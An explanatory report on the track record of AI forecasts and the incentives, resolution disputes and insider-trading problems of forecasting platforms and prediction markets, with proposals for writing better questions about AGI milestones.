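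Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Predicting no change does well on questions about unlikely events that didn't happen, and there were many of these. Using the group's median forecast improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, and there was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule.

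### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

A more successful crowd took part in a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments. It collected forecasts from 421 people for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their medians with the results:

| Measure | Value at the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard maths) | 2%, then 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
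| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 is an expert's level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55%, then 71.7% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

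The benchmark forecasts were mostly good. The Cybench forecast was the least accurate of these, partly because forecasters expected companies not to disclose a model that was good at hacking. The revenue forecast was too low by almost half. The survey's starting figure was out of date, but that explains only some of the error. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and tripling the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion would still have given only $19.2 billion.

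The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. Three of those questions resolved "yes", with median forecasts of 60%, 30% and 65%. Their average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time. The 30% forecast was for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, where forecasters doubted that a model could give a novice much practical help.

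LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's current panel, did much worse on FrontierMath. Todd, who joined in August 2025, forecast a score of 32% for the end of 2026. That was higher than most of the panel's forecasts, but AI had reached 94% by September. The AI Digest crowd predicted a higher score than LEAP did, even though it had less information and was forecasting for an earlier date. Most of its members had some background in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. On this question, who was forecasting mattered more than having several extra months of news.

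LEAP's forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, were also too low. Todd predicted 23% by the end of 2026, again well above the average for experts, superforecasters and the public. AI reached 53% a year before that deadline. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, only the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected 60% or more on the test's hard problems by 2030.

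Todd blames part of his error on arithmetic. When AI improves steadily on a very hard test, its score tends to multiply rather than rise by a fixed amount. A rise from 2% to 4% is therefore equivalent to a rise from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it as equivalent to a rise from 10% to 12%. This kind of mistake grows quickly over a year or two.

Forecasts were furthest off on open problems in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved problem of the Millennium Prize kind, according to Todd. OpenAI's agents settled the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, and Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis two months later. If the chance is the same every year, a median of 2054 implies about a 4% chance by September 2026. Todd had given 7% by the end of 2027. LEAP's experts were closer, giving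 a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve one of the prize problems by 2040.

### Forecasts that were too high

Anyone who concludes that people always underestimate AI should look at *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the crowd's median for the best score by 2023 was about 25 times too high. Traders also overshot on FrontierMath. At one point they gave a 59% chance that the best score in 2025 would be above 50%, on a small Manifold market, *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*

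Some predictions were wrong only about timing. The State of AI Report, an annual review whose writers grade their own predictions, forecast in 2023 that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model. They marked it as a miss a year later, and then it happened. Todd thinks the heads of AI companies make a mild version of this mistake, since things they promised within six months have tended to take six to 18 months. Events have also moved at only 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland and others that describes a very fast route to AGI. But its revenue forecast was too low. It put the leading company's annualized revenue at $38 billion for September 2026, and Anthropic's was around $65 billion.

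Most LEAP forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%, which doesn't fit the idea that AI does well on tests but disappoints in use. They were right that AI wouldn't yet have a large effect on economic growth or employment. These studies hardly cover robotics, so they don't show whether crowds expect too much or too little from robots. That is a serious gap for the strong AGI question, which requires a robot to build a model car.

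The two Manifold markets on AGI by the end of 2025 are weak evidence about the accuracy of crowd forecasts. No system had been generally recognized as AGI by then, so the 5% forecast for AGI was closer to the outcome than the 29% forecast for weak AGI, but events with a 29% chance usually don't happen.

### How the choice of questions affects the record

Researchers build benchmarks out of problems that current models can't solve, so scores start near the bottom, and the best score on record can't fall. When the Hypermind crowd predicted 12.7% on MATH, AI had already scored 6.9%, so the forecast could be at most 5.8 points too high but up to 87 points too low. The largest misses will therefore be mainly underestimates, even if forecasters are unbiased. Checking where each result fell on the crowd's probability curve avoids this problem, and by that standard the first Hypermind forecasts for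 MATH and MMLU were still much too low.

A forecasting question also needs a clear result, and tasks with clear results suit AI because a program can practise on them millions of times and get an exact mark each time. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasting, noticed this when reviewing her ten predictions for 2026 on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026). She had given five easier tasks an 80% chance each and five harder ones a 20% chance each, which implied that about five would come true by December.

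By mid-August, AI had clearly managed two of the milestones, completing a Pokémon game about as well as a ten-year-old and solving the hardest problem at that year's Olympiad. It had probably managed a third, a simple story game. Cotra thought a fourth, a paper good enough for a top mathematics journal, had come true "in spirit", because AI had proved the theorems but explained them badly. Nobody had shown an AI organising a child's birthday party from start to finish, and AI was far from being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests. Cotra judged that AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than expected overall, though it was far ahead of expectations only in mathematics and not in party planning.

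Progress in the same year might have looked slow if the list had contained eight kinds of event planning and two kinds of mathematics. The studies above contain a lot of mathematics, coding and exam questions, and very little work that involves other people, physical objects or weeks of changing plans. Forecasters have underestimated progress since 2021 on the subjects these studies cover, but this is weak evidence about other kinds of work, which include much of what people mean by AGI.

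### From short questions to AGI

In its 2023 review, Metaculus cautioned that a good record across many AI questions doesn't guarantee that any particular forecast is accurate. AGI is especially hard to forecast because it is so far outside the conditions under which forecasters built their records.

Half of the yes/no questions in Dillon's study lasted 77 days or less. In 2015, Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could look 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could look 60 days ahead, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Prieto found no strong evidence that accuracy was worse at two years than at under one, which is mildly encouraging, but AGI forecasts run to 2050 and beyond. It is also unclear how far skill at ordinary questions carries over to unusual ones, which Astral Codex Ten's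 *The AI Forecasting Agenda* lists as an unsolved problem even for AI forecasters.

People who agree about every benchmark can also disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. In 2025, Lifland's median was around 2031, while Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, argued that AGI was several decades away. Epoch AI attributes much of that gap to their views of benchmarks, which Erdil considers a poorer guide to AGI progress than Lifland does. Scoring both men's FrontierMath forecasts therefore can't settle their disagreement. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to outdo human workers by 2030 were about as accurate on the 2025 questions as people who expected it later.

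The Forecasting Research Institute set up the XPT partly to learn whether people who are accurate in the short run share a view of the long run. So far, the correlations between accuracy on the first 38 questions and beliefs about long-term risks to humanity are all close to zero. The AGI questions are still open, and the two sides' answers were far apart, according to Rose Hadshar's summary of the results. One question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence*, would affirm that AGI exists.

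| XPT question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 9% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 46% |
| One system passes a two-hour Turing test, knowledge and coding tests and *Montezuma's Revenge* | Median 2060 | Median 2046 |

The experts' figures for the Bostrom question come from only five AI specialists. The definition of AGI also made a big difference to the forecasts. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070 when the question described cheap AI that could fully replace human labour. A larger group answered that survey, but that alone seems unlikely to explain why the probability was lower than the tournament's figure for 2050.

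The first Bostrom question will resolve in 2030, but the result will reveal little about the forecasters' accuracy. If Bostrom says no, the superforecasters' 1% will get a Brier score of 0.0001 and the experts' 9% will get 0.008, both excellent. If he says yes, the scores will be 0.98 and 0.83, both terrible. Checking whether forecasters are calibrated, so that events they give a 20% chance happen about a fifth of the time, requires many forecasts with known outcomes, and AGI under any one definition arrives only once. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, lists the lack of such forecasts as a basic weakness of the field.

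The early scores will also favour people who forecast early dates. As with Dillon's date questions, an AGI question that resolves in the next few years will do so because the system came early, while people who said 2060 can't be proved right for decades.

Forecasts with early dates can be checked sooner, but even these are hard to score. In spring 2023, the Metaculus crowd gave weak AGI a 25% chance of arriving by July 2024 and a 50% chance by January 2026. Both dates have passed and the question is still open. If GPT-6 Astra turns out to be the first qualifying system, the crowd's median was about eight months too early, which would be a very good forecast. If administrators decide that an older model had already met the conditions in 2025, the median was slightly too late.

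## Do scores and prices reward honest forecasts about distant milestones?

Scores and prices only weakly reward honest forecasts about distant milestones. On Metaculus, an honest forecast about AGI still has the best expected score, but the points are so few and so far off that a careless forecaster loses almost nothing. Traders have more reason to take care because they have money at stake, but they can profit from a favourable ruling or advance news of a release without knowing anything about the long-term future of AI.

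### Points on a question that closes in 2200

The weak AGI question opened in January 2020, and Metaculus has scheduled it to close on 1 January 2200. Forecasters earn no points on it until it resolves, and they will earn few even then, because Metaculus averages each score over a question's whole scheduled life, here 180 years, and counts the time after an early resolution as zero.

Suppose the question resolves on 3 September 2027, the crowd's latest median. Someone who started forecasting at the beginning of 2026 will have had a forecast in place for 20 months, or 0.9% of the 180 years. Metaculus caps scores on date questions at 183, so a perfect forecast throughout those 20 months would earn 1.7 points, and the worst possible forecast would lose 2.1. The average score across all resolved questions about dates and quantities was 13.

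Metaculus has a good reason for counting the years left after an early resolution as zero. A question such as "Will a new human land on the Moon before 2030?" can resolve early only if the answer is yes, so if the site ignored those years, forecasters could gain by entering nearly 100% at first and lowering it later. The rule prevents this, but it also makes the reward tiny when the closing date is far away. With a closing date of 2040, the perfect forecast above would earn about 15 points.

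Accuracy medals take even longer. According to Metaculus' *Medals FAQ*, a question counts towards the period in which it was due to close, even if it resolves early, so nobody can win an accuracy medal before the end of 2199 for forecasting weak AGI. This rule stops people who predict early dates from looking accurate merely because those dates can be checked first. Metaculus awards medals for comments and question writing every year, and a question's author gets credit each year for everyone who forecast on it that year, so people can win medals for writing or discussing the weak AGI question long before anyone can win one for forecasting it accurately.

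By default, a forecast can stand for up to a tenth of a question's lifetime, which is 18 years here, so one from the opening week could last until January 2038. Newer forecasts get more weight, but the weighting depends on the order of the forecasts, not their age. If nobody updated for a year, the newest forecasts would still dominate the median despite being a year old. Metaculus added a button for reaffirming forecasts because some "grow stale" (*Now You Can Reaffirm Your Predictions*). Clicking it resubmits the same forecast as a new one, which restores its weight but earns no extra points.

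None of this gives forecasters a reason to lie, but they have little incentive to research details such as Atari emulators when a question that closes next month would reward the effort sooner. Bloggers made a similar complaint about the points system that Metaculus used until late 2023. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, everyone agreed that the old rule was proper, but critics objected that it didn't reward effort or good judgement about when to forecast. On many questions, a user could gain points even if their forecast was as wrong as possible.

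The 1,800 people who have forecast weak AGI presumably did so out of interest, and many may have thought hard about it. But someone who wanted to push the date earlier for publicity would lose at most a couple of points. The median is a much better safeguard than the score, because that person would have to recruit about 40 others to move it.

### The cost of waiting for a dollar

A trader has to pay now for a contract that may not pay out for years. If an event has a probability p and the contract pays one dollar after T years, a trader who could earn a yearly return r elsewhere should pay at most

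price = p / (1 + r)^T

If a trader thinks an event has a 60% chance and can earn 4% a year elsewhere, a contract that pays $1 in four years if the event happens is worth 0.60 / 1.04⁴ dollars to them today, or about 51 cents. Anyone who reads that price as a probability will think the event is nine percentage points less likely than the trader does.

The same calculation applies to bets against the event, and it pushes the price the other way. A "no" contract has a 40% chance of paying, so it is worth 34 cents to this trader. "Yes" and "no" together always pay one dollar, so their prices add up to about a dollar, and "no" costs 34 cents when "yes" costs 66. The trader would buy "yes" below 51 cents and "no" when "yes" is above 66. Between those prices, the trader has no reason to correct the price, even if it is several points off.

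For unlikely events, the price is more likely to be too high. Suppose everyone agrees that a company has a 2% chance of announcing AGI within four years. A "no" share is worth 98 cents in four years, or 84 cents today after discounting, so nobody gains by betting against the announcement unless "yes" costs more than 16 cents. A few enthusiasts could keep the price at 10 cents because nobody would profit by correcting it. The effect is much smaller over a few months. Polymarket's contract on OpenAI announcing AGI by the end of 2026 stood at 12% in June, and discounting until December could account for only about two of those points.

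A platform can remove most of the problem by paying interest on open positions. Kalshi pays 3.5% a year on cash and open positions, though it can change the rate at any time. To earn it, customers must be in the United States and keep an average balance of at least $250. Polymarket pays 4%, but only on 13 markets, which cover elections, national leaders and a ceasefire in Ukraine. None of them is about AI. Interactive Brokers pays 3.13% on the value of its own forecast contracts.

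The table shows how much interest helps with the 60% event. The 7% is roughly the average annual return on a diversified portfolio of shares. Economist Writing Every Day's *Long-Run Prediction Markets Just Got More Accurate* uses this comparison to explain why long bets used to be poor investments.

| Return available elsewhere | Interest on the position | Trader buys "yes" below | Trader buys "no" when "yes" is above |
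|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | None | 51 cents | 66 cents |
| 4% | 3.5% | 59 cents | 61 cents |
| 7% | None | 46 cents | 69 cents |
| 7% | 3.5% | 53 cents | 65 cents |

The interest Kalshi pays nearly matches what traders could earn in a savings account, but not what they could expect to earn from shares. People who expect AGI soon may be the hardest to attract, because many of them probably expect shares in AI companies to earn far more than 7%.

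### What is a payout worth after AGI?

AGI could also change the value of the money that a contract on it pays. The payout would be worthless if AI killed everyone, and an extra dollar would matter less than it does today if AI made everyone rich. People who expect either outcome have little reason to buy "yes", however likely they think AGI is, so the price could be far too low.

The size of the effect depends on v, the value of a dollar if AGI arrives compared with its value if it doesn't. Leaving interest aside, a trader should pay at most

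price = pv / (pv + 1 − p)

With p at 60% and v at 1, the price is 60 cents. If a dollar is worth half as much after AGI, the price falls to 43 cents, and if it is worth a tenth as much, to 13 cents. But v could also be above 1. A translator who expects AGI to take away her income would value a dollar more in that future, and at a v of 2 she should pay 75 cents. For her the contract works as insurance, so the price won't necessarily be too low.

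The usual reply is that traders can sell the contract before it resolves. Someone who buys at 43 cents can sell at 60 if evidence for AGI mounts, while money is still useful. This works as long as someone else is willing to buy. If everyone came to expect a worthless payout, the last buyer would have nobody to sell to, earlier buyers would foresee this, and the price would fall today. Resale therefore helps most when traders disagree about what AGI will do, as they do now.

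A better reply is that most existing contracts would pay out long before any upheaval. Kalshi pays when a company says it has AGI, and a dollar will probably buy about as much the day after that announcement as it did the day before. Even the Metaculus crowd, which expects events to move fast, forecasts a gap of more than two years between weak AGI and superintelligence.

The argument is much stronger for questions about extinction itself. The Metaculus crowd puts the chance that humans are extinct five years after AGI at 1%. If humans do go extinct, nobody will be around to score the forecasts. If they survive, a forecaster who believes the chance is 20% would score +68 for entering that number and +99.9 for entering the minimum of 0.1%, before any averaging over time. The scoring rule is therefore no longer proper, because forecasters can expect a higher score by understating the risk.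 The 1% may be sincere, but the scoring gave those forecasters no reason to enter a higher number.

### Making money from the wording

Metaculus compares a question's resolution criteria to a legal contract, and some traders read such criteria as a lawyer would. The 2026 Polymarket contract on an AI winning Olympiad gold shows how profitable this can be. Someone who noticed in June that the sources named in its rules might never report a win could have bought "no" shares for about 18 cents each. By August the shares were worth about 80 cents, so this trader would have quadrupled their money while being right about how good AI was at mathematics. However, the market held too little money for anyone to make a fortune.

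A trade like this isn't dishonest, and it makes the price a better forecast of the payout, but less useful to most readers, who want a guide to AI. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, has complained that prediction markets and Metaculus "are constantly trying to screw you over by gaming resolution criteria". He gave no examples, and the charge fits the markets better than Metaculus, where forecasters don't take each other's money. Alexander hopes that AI systems that make forecasts will make it unnecessary to rely on either, but someone would still have to write resolution criteria to check those systems' accuracy.

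Traders can also try to influence the ruling. When a Polymarket dispute goes to a vote, holders of the UMA token argue about the answer on the chat platform Discord and share links to support their side. On Manifold, most of the people proposing rules for the abandoned series of AGI markets held bets on the result.

### Polymarket's voters and Kalshi's staff

A disputed Polymarket contract can pass through several rounds before a final vote, weighted by how many UMA tokens each voter holds. UMA fines voters who end up in the minority. This directly rewards them for guessing how others will vote, though it is meant to push them towards the right answer. A voter who thinks the correct answer under the rules is clearly "yes", but predicts that most others will vote "no", would expect to lose money by voting "yes".

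One dispute in 2026 was over a Polymarket contract on whether the company Strategy would sell any bitcoin by 31 May. Strategy sold 32 bitcoin for about $2.5 million between 26 and 31 May but didn't disclose the sale until 1 June. The contract's rules referred to when the sale happened, not when the company announced it, according to Protos' *Strategy's BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray*. Polymarket nevertheless added a note that confirmation after the deadline didn't count. "No" won with 98.6% of the voting power, as The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* reports. "Yes" seems the better answer under the rules as Protos describes them.

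A similar argument could easily arise over AI, because companies often have a model working for months before they announce it. Polymarket's AGI contract avoids this by requiring an announcement, but it also accepts a consensus of credible reporting, which hasn't always settled disputes, even about things much easier to recognise than AGI. Protos describes a contract on whether Volodymyr Zelenskyy had worn a suit to a NATO meeting, which resolved "no" although several news outlets described the outfit as a suit.

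UMA lets people vote on contracts they have bet on. A Wall Street Journal analysis republished by Mint found at least one such voter in more than 300 disputes over a year, or nearly one in five. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets held more than half of the votes. Barron's (2026) took a random sample of 50 votes from a four-month period and found voters with active bets on the contract in 36 of them. In every case, they voted the way they had bet. The two analyses covered different periods and may have linked wallets differently, which could explain the gap between their figures.

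Voting in line with a bet doesn't prove corruption, because someone who sincerely thinks the answer is "no" would both bet and vote that way. A spokesman for the foundation that oversees UMA said it had never seen credible evidence of manipulation, and blamed the complaints on traders who had lost money. But anyone with a large enough bet has a reason to vote for the answer that pays, even if it's wrong, and most voters are anonymous.

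Kalshi's own staff settle its disputes. Under a rule the company filed with its federal regulator, Kalshi sets a "fair payout allocation" between the two sides when missing data or some other problem prevents it from determining the outcome. For example, if Kalshi couldn't decide whether the Navier–Stokes result was a proof or a disproof, it might pay each side 50 cents.

That possibility affects the price too. Suppose traders see a 60% chance of a clear "yes", a 20% chance of a clear "no" and a 20% chance of an even split. "Yes" is then worth 70 cents rather than 60. On Kalshi, a named, regulated company is at least responsible for the decision and nobody can buy votes, but customers have to trust the company's judgement.

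### Inside knowledge of AI releases

Employees of AI companies often know when a new model is coming out. In December 2025, traders using a few Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by 13 December. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts made more than $13,000 between them, according to Drew in *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*. The traders may have had inside information, followed rumours or been lucky.

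In at least one other case that went beyond suspicion, OpenAI fired an employee after an internal investigation found that the person had used confidential company information in connection with prediction markets, Gizmodo reported. OpenAI's policies forbid this. The data company Unusual Whales also flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 cryptocurrency wallets, going back to March 2023, some of them bets on the release dates of GPT-5 and the video generator Sora. It looked for signs such as new accounts and unusually large bets, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. Some lucky gamblers would also show these signs, so the signs alone don't prove insider trading.

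In the largest known insider trading case at an AI company, US prosecutors charged a Google engineer with using confidential search data to make more than $1.2 million on Polymarket, partly by predicting the most searched person of 2025, according to Android Authority's *A Google employee allegedly used insider info to manipulate Polymarket bets*. The case did not involve AI releases. Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026) reports that his lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges in September 2026.

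On 26 October 2026, a federal court in New York let the first indictment for insider trading on a prediction market go ahead, against a soldier accused of betting on a secret military operation. The court ruled that US commodities law covers trading on misappropriated information, according to Legal 500's *Court Allows First Prediction Market Insider Trading Prosecution To Proceed* (2026). It left open whether these contracts fall under that law, which will depend on the facts at trial. If they do, an engineer who bet on an employer's secret release date could face a similar charge.

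Kalshi itself punishes insider trading. It suspended a video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast for two years and fined him $20,000 over about $4,000 of suspiciously successful trades on MrBeast's videos, the Associated Press (2026) reported. By mid-May 2026, Kalshi had flagged more than 400 suspicious trades that year, according to Reuters' *Prediction markets see surge in suspicious trades as popularity explodes* (2026). Insiders are hard to catch because, as a former US securities regulator told Reuters, there is often no way to know who had the information.

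Some people argue that insider trading informs the public. If an OpenAI employee knows a model is coming out on Thursday and buys "yes" on Tuesday, the price rises and the public gets two days' warning. Semafor's *The digital casinos need pit bosses* concedes that platforms benefit when insiders push odds towards the right answer, but argues that big trading firms will stay away if they expect to trade against insiders.

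A market-making firm makes money by standing ready to buy and sell. Suppose it thinks a release this week is 50% likely. One trader in ten is an insider, who buys "yes" if the release is coming and sells if it isn't, while the others buy or sell at random. If the release is coming, 55% of orders will be purchases, and if it isn't, 45% will be. A buy order therefore raises the firm's estimate to 55% and a sell order lowers it to 45%, so the firm has to charge at least 55 cents for "yes" and can pay at most 45. If three traders in ten are insiders, those prices become 65 and 35 cents. Ordinary traders lose more on every trade, and many of them will leave.

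Inside knowledge is of little benefit for distant milestones. An OpenAI employee may know about a release weeks ahead, and perhaps about an unreleased model's abilities some months ahead, but nobody there has inside knowledge of whether AGI will exist in 2035.

Contracts on a company's announcement carry a further risk, because an insider might bring about the event. In June 2026, a "yes" share in Kalshi's contract on whether any company would announce AGI before 2030 cost 71 cents. The founder of a small AI company could have bought shares, announced AGI and collected a dollar for each, provided the company had enough press coverage to qualify. Kalshi could punish the founder only if it traced the trades.

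## How can better questions about AI milestones be written?

Question writers can improve their questions by settling likely disputes in advance, naming someone to settle the rest, and writing a headline that goes no further than the criteria. Even then, the conditions that are easiest to check are often not the most important. In Metaculus's example, "Will we be ready for AGI when it arrives?" matters much more than how Alibaba's Qwen model will do on Chatbot Arena, but nobody could settle it as written, while the Qwen result is easy to check.

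### Could a clairvoyant answer it?

Metaculus' *Question Writing* guidelines tell question writers to specify units and time zones, and to apply the "clairvoyance test" of Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies superforecasters. As *‘Operationalizable’ questions* explains, a question passes if a genuine clairvoyant could look into the future and give a definite answer. "Will the US decline as a world power?" fails because the clairvoyant would have to ask what counts as decline. The weak AGI question also fails, because a clairvoyant who saw GPT-6 Astra play *Montezuma's Revenge* would have to ask whether pausing the game is allowed.

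A question can pass this test and still mislead. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* discusses a question about whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. It did, but the question resolved "no" because the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which never came. A clairvoyant could have foreseen both the launch and the missing confirmation. The essay calls such criteria well specified but misaligned.

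Metaculus's *Question Approval Checklist* includes checking whether the headline makes a stronger or weaker claim than the criteria. *Best practices for question writing* also warns of "trivial pathways". A start-up announcing AGI just to collect on a Kalshi contract would be an example.

Writing questions this carefully takes time. A commenter on *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* thought the average Manifold market was far too vague, but expected many people to stop writing markets if Manifold required as much precision as Metaculus.

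### Several definitions at once

A platform can ask the same people about several definitions of AGI on the same day, so that differences between the answers can't come from who is forecasting. Sarma and colleagues suggest three useful stages: a capability exists, probably inside the company that developed it; widely used products include it; and it measurably affects productivity, jobs or national security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

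The stages also make some errors easy to catch. A system can't be in wide use before it exists, so anyone who puts a 40% chance on wide use by 2030 must put at least 40% on the system existing by then.

Asking three questions takes more of forecasters' attention than asking one. Each question needs its own forecasts and updates, and each may attract too few people. News reports can also still quote whichever date is most striking.

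### Combining small questions into an index

Metaculus also combines small questions into indexes, which run from −100 to 100. An index's author chooses the questions, decides whether a "yes" to each should move the index up or down, and weights each question by how informative it is. In July 2026, Metaculus listed an eight-question AGI 2030 Readiness Index and a 21-question AI Diffusion Index about how quickly society adopts AI.

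The eight readiness questions came from a workshop at The Curve, an AI conference, in November 2024. Participants assumed that AGI would arrive in 2030 and wrote three questions they would ask an oracle about the world just before then. They cut down the list, and each person then distributed ten points among the remaining questions. Two tied for first in this preliminary vote, one about laws on safety policies, outside audits and transparency at AI companies, and the other about a public list of AI safety incidents. Metaculus links to the current weights in its *AGI Readiness Index* and invites readers to dispute them.

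A simple way to calculate such an index is

index = 100 × Σ w·d·(2p − 1) / Σ w

where p is the forecast probability of "yes", w is the weight, and d is 1 if "yes" is good news and −1 if it is bad. Here is an invented example with two sets of weights:

| Question | Chance of "yes" | "Yes" moves the index | First weights | Second weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A law requires outside audits | 70% | Up | 5 | 2 |
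| A public incident list exists | 40% | Up | 3 | 3 |
| A leading company drops its safety policy | 60% | Down | 2 | 5 |
| Index | | | +10 | −8 |

The same forecasts give a positive index with one set of weights and a negative one with the other. A value of 0 is also hard to interpret, because it could mean even odds on every question, or certain success on half and certain failure on the rest.

Averages can also hide a serious weakness. In Manifold's market on the Hendrycks definition of AGI, a system that scored 100% on nine of the ten abilities and 55% on long-term memory would average 95.5% and pass the 95% threshold, though it might do very badly in a job.

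### A panel with a deadline

Question writers can avoid relying on tests that nobody runs by having a panel rule on a fixed date. *Long list of AI questions* includes a question about a resolution council's "best estimate" of the computing used in the largest AI training run, as of 1 January of various years. Companies often keep that figure secret, so a question about the true number might never resolve, but a council can always give an estimate.

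*Systematizing Epistemics* describes a choice between writing a question's details in advance and stating principles and a procedure for deciding them later. The second approach copes better with surprises but gives the judges more power.

Several judges are better than one if they think independently. If each of five judges has an 80% chance of interpreting the criteria as the author intended, a majority will do so 94% of the time. The gain is smaller if the judges all come from the same laboratory or read the same blogs. Some judges will also leave if the question stays open for a decade.

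### Economic effects

Economic measures are closer than exam scores to what many people care about. In 2025, the median expert surveyed by Murphy and colleagues expected that by 2030 AI would assist with 18% of US work hours, about four times the level at the time, and use 7% of the country's electricity.

In June 2026, Metaculus showed a 70% chance that the annual revenue rate of the top two AI labs would exceed $1 trillion in 2030, but only nine people had forecast on the question. It specifies 2026 dollars, so inflation alone can't produce a "yes". However, revenue can stay flat while use grows, for example if prices halve and customers use twice as much AI.

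Economic effects can also come late. Sarma and colleagues cite research showing that American factories' productivity rose two to four decades after they began to adopt electricity. AI will probably spread faster, but a question about productivity could still resolve years after the capability appeared.

Surveys are quicker but depend on people's impressions. For Metaculus' *What percentage of business leaders will describe their deployment of AI* (2025), just three forecasters estimated that 75.4% would call it "mature" in 2029. The business leaders may be poor judges of this. In a 2025 experiment that Sarma and colleagues describe, experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, but people may still misjudge how much they help.

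### Conditional questions

A conditional question asks how likely one event is if another happens. An example is "How likely is AGI by 2032 if the United States requires licences for large training runs?" Sarma and colleagues recommend such questions because a government can't tell from a 20% forecast alone whether its choices would change that chance.

Platforms have to cancel the question and refund traders if the condition isn't met. A harder problem, which Astral Codex Ten explains with an example about elections and the economy, is that a conditional forecast doesn't measure cause and effect. Suppose that fast and slow AI progress are equally likely, and that fast progress makes politicians more likely to pass a licensing law:

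| | Chance of the law | AGI by 2032 with the law | AGI by 2032 without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | 80% | 60% | 80% |
| Slow progress | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Overall | 50% | 50% | 32% |

The licensing law makes AGI by 2032 less likely whether progress is fast or slow. But the correct conditional forecasts are 50% with the law and 32% without it, because the law usually passes when progress is fast. Someone who took the difference between these forecasts as the law's effect would conclude that licences speed up AI. Asking for separate forecasts under fast and slow progress fixes this example, but forecasters would need many more branches to cover everything that might influence whether a law passes.

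### Rules for changing the rules

Some criteria will stop working however carefully the author writes them. Metaculus' *Question Template* has an optional change log for recording the date of each edit, the editor's username and a summary of the change. A complete log for the two AGI questions would have shown when the SAT and MMLU tests became easier.

Question writers could also specify in the original criteria what administrators may change. A sensible rule would let administrators replace a discontinued test with one that people find equally hard, but not lower a pass mark. Administrators would record the median before and after every edit. For a larger change, they would close the old question to new forecasts and open another. This would avoid combining forecasts made under very different criteria in one chart, but it would split the crowd and leave some old questions with no way to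 be resolved.

### What the RAND review recommends

Sarma and colleagues' review, published in April 2026, found that AGI forecasting lacks resolved forecasts, tests that resist gaming, current information about what AI systems can do, and independent checks of influential forecasting models. It recommends frequent tournaments about milestones 6 to 24 months away, with standard question formats and separate records for AI researchers, superforecasters and markets. Forecasters with better records could then carry more weight on long-range questions.

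The recommendation is sound, but the tournaments would have to be large. Suppose the true chance of "yes" on every question is 70%, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 60%. The first will have a better Brier score by (0.7 − 0.6)², or 0.01, on average. On a single question, however, luck typically moves the difference by about 0.09. The better forecaster's lead reaches twice its standard error after

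(2 × 0.0917 / 0.01)² ≈ 340 questions

That assumes the questions are independent, but questions about AI milestones aren't. Even a clear winner's AGI forecasts might not deserve more weight, since accuracy on short-term questions has so far shown almost no connection with beliefs about long-term risk.

The review also argues that platforms' AGI dates are probably too early compared with expert surveys, because checkable criteria are narrower and so easier to meet. This explanation is plausible for exams, but less so for the model car task or the Turing test.

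Large language models drafted most of the review, and its human authors directed and checked the work. They concede that most of their research agenda wouldn't matter if AGI arrived very soon, because the new institutions and measurements would come too late.

### Rewriting the *Montezuma's Revenge* condition

The original condition gives a system the equivalent of 100 hours of play to learn the game and explore all 24 rooms. Here is one way to settle the disputes about it:

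| Issue | New wording |
|---|---|
| Game | Three judges commission a secret version of the game with 24 rearranged rooms. At least three of five people who have never played must be able to visit every room within ten hours. |
| Pausing | The game may wait for each move. The limit is 21.6 million frames (100 hours at 60 frames a second), and each run must end within 30 days. |
| Prior exposure | The system may have any training, including on the original game, but neither it nor its developers may have seen the new rooms. |
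| Tools | The system gets the screen image and a one-page guide to the controls. It may take notes and run code that it writes during the run. It may not use the internet, read the game's memory, reload saved positions or get help from people. |
| Attempts | The developer registers one version of the system for three runs, each without notes from the others. Restarts count towards the frame limit. The system must visit all 24 rooms in at least two runs. |
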